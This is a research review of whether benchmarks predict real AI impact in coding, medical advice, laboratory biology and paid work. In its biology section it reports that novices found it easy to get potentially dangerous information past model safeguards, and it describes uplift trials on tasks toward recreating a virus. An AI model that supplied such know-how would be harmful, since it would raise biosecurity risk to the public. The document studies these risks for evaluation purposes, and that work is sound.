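|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Problems that develop slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain, wouldn't show up in this measure. Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI-written pull requests had given them more to review, and that low-effort submissions from newcomers were adding to the load.

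He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company would gain, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending. They also have no measure of what the additional code achieved for customers.

### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang come closer to measuring that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. They distinguish three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that take a task and work alone.

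Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to about 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller for outcomes closer to a finished product.

| Outcome per developer | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
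| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The increase in lines of code greatly overstated the tools' effect on software releases, which rose by 30%. Yet the tools ranked in fairly similar order on both measures. Autocomplete alone raised releases by only 10%, so the more capable set of tools also had the larger effect on releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that the effects tracked the timing of major model launches. Their study was better able to detect this than the one at a single company because it covered many more developers.

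Released software has no impact until someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest benefits could be. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just before they would have become busier anyway, although the matching and several other checks reduce this risk.

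### The bottleneck in numbers

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, meaning steps that still depend on human effort. Suppose that writing code is 30% of the work of producing a piece of software, and AI halves the time it takes. Coding now takes 15% of the original total and everything else still takes 70%, so the whole job takes 85% as long as before, a saving of 15%. If coding is a share p of the work and AI makes it s times as fast, the new total is

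(1 − p) + p/s.

If coding takes 30% of project time (p = 0.3), making it ten times as fast reduces the total to 73% of the original. Even if coding took no time, the total would be 70%, so a team could finish at most 1.43 times as many projects.

Differences between models also shrink. Going from a model that makes coding twice as fast to one that makes it four times as fast reduces total project time from 85% to 77.5% of the original. The next doubling saves less than four percentage points, and the one after that less than two. The better coding model still produces the better outcome, but differences between teams or projects could easily hide such a small advantage.

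AI can also make the other steps slower. If review took 20% of the original work time and AI-written code takes 75% longer to review, the extra review time equals 15% of the original total, which cancels the entire saving from faster coding.

Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model in which additional code can partly make up for limited human effort. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input can't replace the other at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Their estimate is 0.25. If code and human effort have equal weight at some stage, and human effort stays fixed at 1, that elasticity gives

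output = (½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3),

where x is the amount of code coming in, compared with before. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

These limits hold only while the other steps stay the same. A company can automate review, as the one above did, or move people from coding to whatever is holding up the work. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a case for larger gains at Anthropic, which reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under several standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Kwa stresses that it does not mean eight times as much research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's case, and outsiders will struggle to settle the question because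 Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Time horizons and real work

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

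A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that the human times are for people with little prior context. Someone who has worked on a project for years might need a small fraction of that time, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in 27 hours. Models can still complete some tasks longer than their horizon. In April 2026 METR reported that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

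The task lengths are uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

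Even a stable doubling time doesn't imply steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

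OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, as Newsroom America also reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. A gap in level alone, even one this large, wouldn't prevent time horizons from ranking models correctly, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using them to forecast when AI will be able to do a particular job. Such forecasts are harder still because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

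## Medical advice: exam scores and the decisions of people using chatbots

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but the exam questions list the relevant symptoms, and nobody has to act on the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not know which symptoms to mention, and can't check the answer the way a developer can usually check a model's code by running it.

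### A randomized trial with the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people make medical decisions. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

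| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, they were significantly worse at naming a condition.

The gap between the models' scores on their own and those of people using them is about 60 points for naming a condition but only about 12 for choosing the next step, which probably matters more for a person's health. The second gap is smaller mainly because the models alone were mediocre at choosing the next step. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which argues against letting models triage patients without a clinician, concludes that the models don't lack knowledge. That fits the results for naming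 conditions better than those for deciding what to do. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions (99.2%) and the worst at recommending the next step (48.8%), according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, so a buyer who chose by diagnostic knowledge would have picked the model that gave the worst advice. Three models are too few for a meaningful correlation.

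### Where the information was lost

The chat logs show that the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations. So about 22 to 30 points of the 60-point drop had already occurred by the time the model answered. At least another 30 points disappeared between the model's answers and the participant's final choice. (These are net figures, since some participants may have found a relevant condition that the model missed.)

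Some of the early errors occurred because users left out information. In one case, Command R+ missed gallstones because the participant hadn't said where the pain was. Other errors came from the models, as when GPT-4o treated nearly identical descriptions of a headache as an emergency in one conversation and a minor complaint in another. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* adds that people often didn't know what information a model needed, and that the models' replies tended to mix good and bad advice.

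That mixture helps explain the later losses. According to The Decoder, the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants kept 1.33, of which about a third were correct. If each successful conversation contained one relevant condition, 30% to 33% of the models' suggestions were relevant, so participants chose from the list about as well as chance. A participant who copied everything the model suggested would have included a relevant condition 65% to 73% of the time, far more often than the control group. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that the right diagnosis often came up during a chat but that the user no longer considered it a real possibility by the end.

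### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues compared these results with two cheaper kinds of test. One was MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did in the study. In some cases, the model scored above 80% and its users scored below 20%.

The 26 comparisons are evidence only that exam scores differ in level from the results of people using chatbots. The extreme cases are more worrying, because if an exam score above 80% can accompany a result below 20%, no single correction will turn exam scores into good predictions of those results.

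The other test made the setting more realistic by having the model converse with simulated patients, which are language models told to act as someone with the symptoms. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results did not predict where real people failed. This is probably because language models describe symptoms clearly and recognize good suggestions, so they lack the weaknesses that caused most of the losses with real people. Developers who test medical chatbots on simulated patients may therefore miss the most important problems.

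### Objections and newer models

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the comparison with models "alone" is somewhat misleading, since people with expertise probably wrote the prompts. An outside expert quoted in VentureBeat's *Just add humans* similarly calls the prompts "textbook" and says real people are not. The objection is fair if 94.9% is read as the score a careful patient could achieve. It does little to defend exam benchmarks, because experts write those questions too. It also doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, which involves no expert prompts.

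Other limitations could make the results too pessimistic. The participants were acting out an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better or pay closer attention to the answer, though they might also panic and do worse. Participants also used the models without the system instructions that shape a commercial chatbot's behaviour, and the models date from 2024. OpenAI responded that the version tested has been phased out and that newer models make far fewer errors in its internal data, according to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026). Fewer errors would help, but at least half of the drop in the trial came after the models had named a relevant condition.

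Newer models still depend heavily on the information they are given. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested both models on records of patients with back pain and found that both generally diagnosed better from a structured questionnaire than from the patient's main complaint alone.

A test's format can also change how large the danger appears. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies, based on 64 responses to variations on four cases. The prompts made the model answer with one of four letters and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of those cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4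 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompts, the models' advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the cases were worded as a patient might describe them and the models could answer freely, but all the answers that were not urgent enough still told the patient to get care the same day. When the models got the patient's wording but had to answer with a letter, the rate was 21%.

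The models' rankings also changed. On the full set of 60 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored highest on the original prompts but lowest when they answered patient-style messages in free text. Differences of a few points on 60 cases may be largely noise. A result from an earlier experiment by the same team is harder to attribute to noise. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a lettered option, while two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats.

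Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that 60% of free-text answers on the emergency cases made the next step depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. So newer models may get some of the details that users leave out. But the study had no human users, so it didn't test whether people would answer those questions or follow the advice.

A trial in China could help answer this. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to a registry record on the website Syfrah (2025). Participants read one of 48 cases, made an unaided guess, then revised it using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 and r1. The researchers also tested four models and 33 doctors on the same cases, so they can compare each DeepSeek model's score alone with how much it helped people. The record, last updated in November 2025, gives no results.

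### Trained users and tools that speak up first

The Oxford participants lacked medical training and had to start the conversation themselves. Either could explain the losses. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that diagnosing from incomplete and disorganized information is a central part of clinical training.

Medical students seem to get much more out of a model than the public does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The cases were prepared in advance and came from a single specialty, so the students had less chance to leave out important information than a patient describing a new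 pain would.

Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, reviews a trial of PreA, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist and wrote the specialist a report. The trial analysed 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Consultations fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, and patients who used PreA alone did about as well as those who had help from staff, so patients can evidently complete such an interview by themselves. Basu notes that the time saved excludes the time patients spent with the chatbot, and that the trial did not check diagnoses against a reference standard. The trial therefore can't show whether having the chatbot ask the questions closes the gap found in Oxford.

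### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, gave trained clinicians a tool that offers advice without being asked. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As an officer types notes, the tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to open a red alert before continuing but can ignore its advice. In one case described in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a yellow alert prompted an officer to check the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold, which she had not known to ask about. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

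*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Independent doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, reviewed the notes from a sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, with agreement beyond chance of 0.22 to 0.29.

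The effect seems to have depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. During that month Penda made the tool faster, because slow responses were reaching officers too late. Penda then began coaching officers and telling them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The reduction in treatment errors rose to 12.7%, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Officers' responses to alerts support the same explanation. The tool also ran invisibly for the control group, so Penda could see how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. After the coaching it fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group. GPT-4o's exam scores could not have predicted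 that change, because the model was the same throughout. Penda had decided against slower reasoning models, which do better on hard medical questions, because officers needed an answer before they had moved on.

Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics in 2025, with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. Experts again preferred the notes of officers with the tool, whose odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times those of officers without it. Some of this difference may reflect better note-taking, since the tool prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes.

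Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the raw figures.

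Trained users also failed to follow some good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Unlike in the earlier study, officers received no extra incentives to use the tool.

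The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a smaller, useful one. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so better diagnoses could raise that figure by only about two percentage points. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 26,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.54%, and about 146,000 to detect a fall to 1.8%. Allowing for differences between officers would increase both numbers. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Penda's clinics would need more than three years to enroll that many at the trial's rate, and developers would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

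## Biology: question benchmarks and novices in a laboratory

High scores on biology benchmarks raise fears as well as hopes, because much of the knowledge that helps researchers study a virus could help someone else make one. Those fears grew in early 2025 because OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that o3 did so even on questions from the experts' own specialties.

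### What the virology score measures

Each question on this test has 4 to 10 statements, and the model must identify exactly which are true. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of success with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague.

o3 outscored 94% of experts, but that figure is its rank among them, not the share of questions it answered correctly. The result also doesn't show what an untrained person could do with o3's help.

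Companies could once cite biology benchmarks as evidence that a model was safe, since a model that knew less than an expert probably couldn't replace one. Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR, points out that this argument no longer works, because models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, and that recent models have gained most on difficult tasks that are thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Without studying people, it is hard to establish whether those tasks are relevant.

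### Four times as accurate on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one longer coding task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

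Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The multiple says little about how good the novices became. A blog post about the study, *Novice Uplift?*, puts their accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published ratio probably comes from a statistical adjustment.)

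The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, as in the Oxford study of medical advice. Unlike the Oxford participants, these novices did far better than the control group, probably in part because they could paste in a complete written problem and submit the model's answer unchanged. Some participants also had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. Only ten people did all the written tasks, so the result may depend a good deal on who they were.

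Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information from the models.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gain on another writing task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic applied stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4 partly because of its own trials with novices.

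### From written answers to laboratory work

A good plan doesn't help someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no experience of biological laboratory work. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 completed a routine three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, the o1 group would still lead by at least that much about 26% of the time.

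One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the control group's total as three, but the successes they describe add up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than novices would have achieved alone. The pilot was most useful for finding out how things go wrong. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

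The research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger randomized trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

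The laboratory provided equipment and materials, and participants received goals but no instructions. The tasks covered skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with a low-risk virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
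|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

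Other measures look better for AI. People who used it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead at every step. A statistical model that accounts for this estimated an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

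Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis after the trial that pooled the success rates from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. The estimated probability that AI helps with a typical task was 85.5%, so a modest benefit is the best guess, but no benefit is still quite possible.

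The AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", according to Transformer. This is compatible with Active Site's result, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, including some who had only the internet, and the statement includes no success rate to compare with theirs.

### What nine completions can rule out

So few people finished that chance could easily have changed which group did better. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6% for the internet group. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it, and 150 participants would have been enough to detect that difference. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

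By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 1,500 in each group to detect a rise by a factor of 1.42. Intermediate steps can show a difference with fewer people because more participants complete them. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that these steps are a less direct sign of whether someone could complete the whole sequence.

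The trial is much better at ruling out high success rates. If novices with AI had a true completion rate above about 13%, a group of 77 would very rarely include as few as four who finished. So fewer than one in five novices like these could complete the core tasks in eight weeks with mid-2025 models.

That conclusion is hard to extend to a real attempt to make a weapon. The trial was easier in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. But it was also harder, because they had a fixed number of hours, worked alone and couldn't study between sessions, while someone determined to cause harm might spend a year on the attempt.

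The trial also can't show whether models with higher virology scores help more, because participants could switch between models or use several at once. Active Site chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, so the result is evidence that models with high scores can have little or no effect.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts:

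| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups are small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

The median forecast of 27% was clearly too high, but the forecasters may have been less wrong about how much AI helps. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists' percentages were the least accurate, but their medians imply a multiple of 1.33, almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. They seem to have greatly overestimated novices both with and without AI.

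Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The change in the median is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters in the first survey, where the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

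The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people completed the core tasks with AI and 5% without. Their median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median was 1.3%. The forecasters presumably expected other obstacles to stop many of the additional people who could do the laboratory work, though any risk estimate based on a trial result depends heavily on such assumptions.

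Most forecasters still expected little from the next models, with a median prediction for the AI group of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that most forecasters have underestimated near-term progress on benchmarks, whereas they overestimated the trial's results.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice

Many people took the trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better answers from a model would help only a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey this knowledge better than text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

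Hong and colleagues also considered other explanations. A novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. Participants may also have used the models badly. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells.

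In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a closer analysis of the DNA task. Before starting the hands-on part, each participant had to choose the right materials from a supplied list and decide on a method. This planning requires no manual skill, so a language model should be able to help with it.

The original data suggested that most people had requested the right materials. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 people (21%) then succeeded, so most appeared to have failed at the hands-on work. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their final attempt. They found that many of the 56 had requested several options and later used the wrong ones.

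| Outcome for the AI group on the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made workable choices but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Of the 65 people who failed, almost half (31) had made wrong choices, and about a quarter (17) had made workable ones. Chat transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

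If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41% as an upper limit on the hands-on success rate.

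The recount explains low success in the AI group better than it explains low uplift. People with only the internet had to make the same choices, and 18% of them succeeded. Working out how much bad advice reduced the benefit of AI would require the same breakdown for the internet-only group. In the original data, the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but the recount shows that those requests can be misleading.

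Hands-on skill clearly still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with workable choices failed anyway. The argument is partly about how long that skill takes to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, distinguish basic techniques from the expert judgment needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They think a novice can learn the techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while the judgment takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, and point to the thousands of high-school students who enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems.

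Those students generally have teachers, which a person working in secret would lack. The trial's internet group also had no teachers, so it is a better comparison, but its results can support either side. In that group, 55% succeeded at growing cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only 6.6% completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

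### What only a new trial can show

If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better, which may matter even more because novices often don't know what information to include.

Results like these go out of date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models and found that 44% had largely disappeared by September 2026 and another 34% had weakened considerably. Most of the findings that disappeared were mistakes that newer models no longer make. Wrong advice on the DNA task seems to be one of them. The difficulty of carrying out good advice by hand may last longer, because it also depends on the person.

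Better answers to the old prompts don't show what novices would do with them. Some might not trust the advice, and others might follow it but fail at the hands-on work. New benchmarks leave the same question open. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, partly because images chosen for scientific papers can be less ambiguous than the ones researchers see every day. These tasks are more realistic, but they test agents without a novice in the laboratory.

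METR's Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial, wants similar trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Developers released four leading models while the trial was running.

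Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once participants are in place. A future trial could randomly assign each person to one of several models, some with much lower virology scores than others. If people with the higher-scoring models got further, that would be the first direct evidence that the benchmark predicts how much a model helps a novice. The result still might not hold for trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes and may be the more dangerous users.

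## Paid work: job benchmarks, completed jobs and economic statistics

Companies pay for finished work, so a test made of real jobs should predict economic impact better than one made of exam questions. Since 2025 several groups have built such tests from work that professionals had already done. They give an AI model the professional's instructions and files, then judge what it produces. The results depend heavily on which jobs the groups choose, and the same model can score above 80% on one benchmark and below 10% on another.

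### GDPval and single pieces of work

OpenAI designed its benchmark, GDPval, to represent the computer work that matters most to the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, those with the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which would take an expert an average of seven hours each.

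Experts compare unlabelled work by a model and by a professional in their own occupation, and say which is better. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In 2025 the top model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. Pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time, so the scores partly reflect the graders' taste.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. The prompt contains all the context, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. In a separate experiment, models performed worse when the prompt gave them less context.

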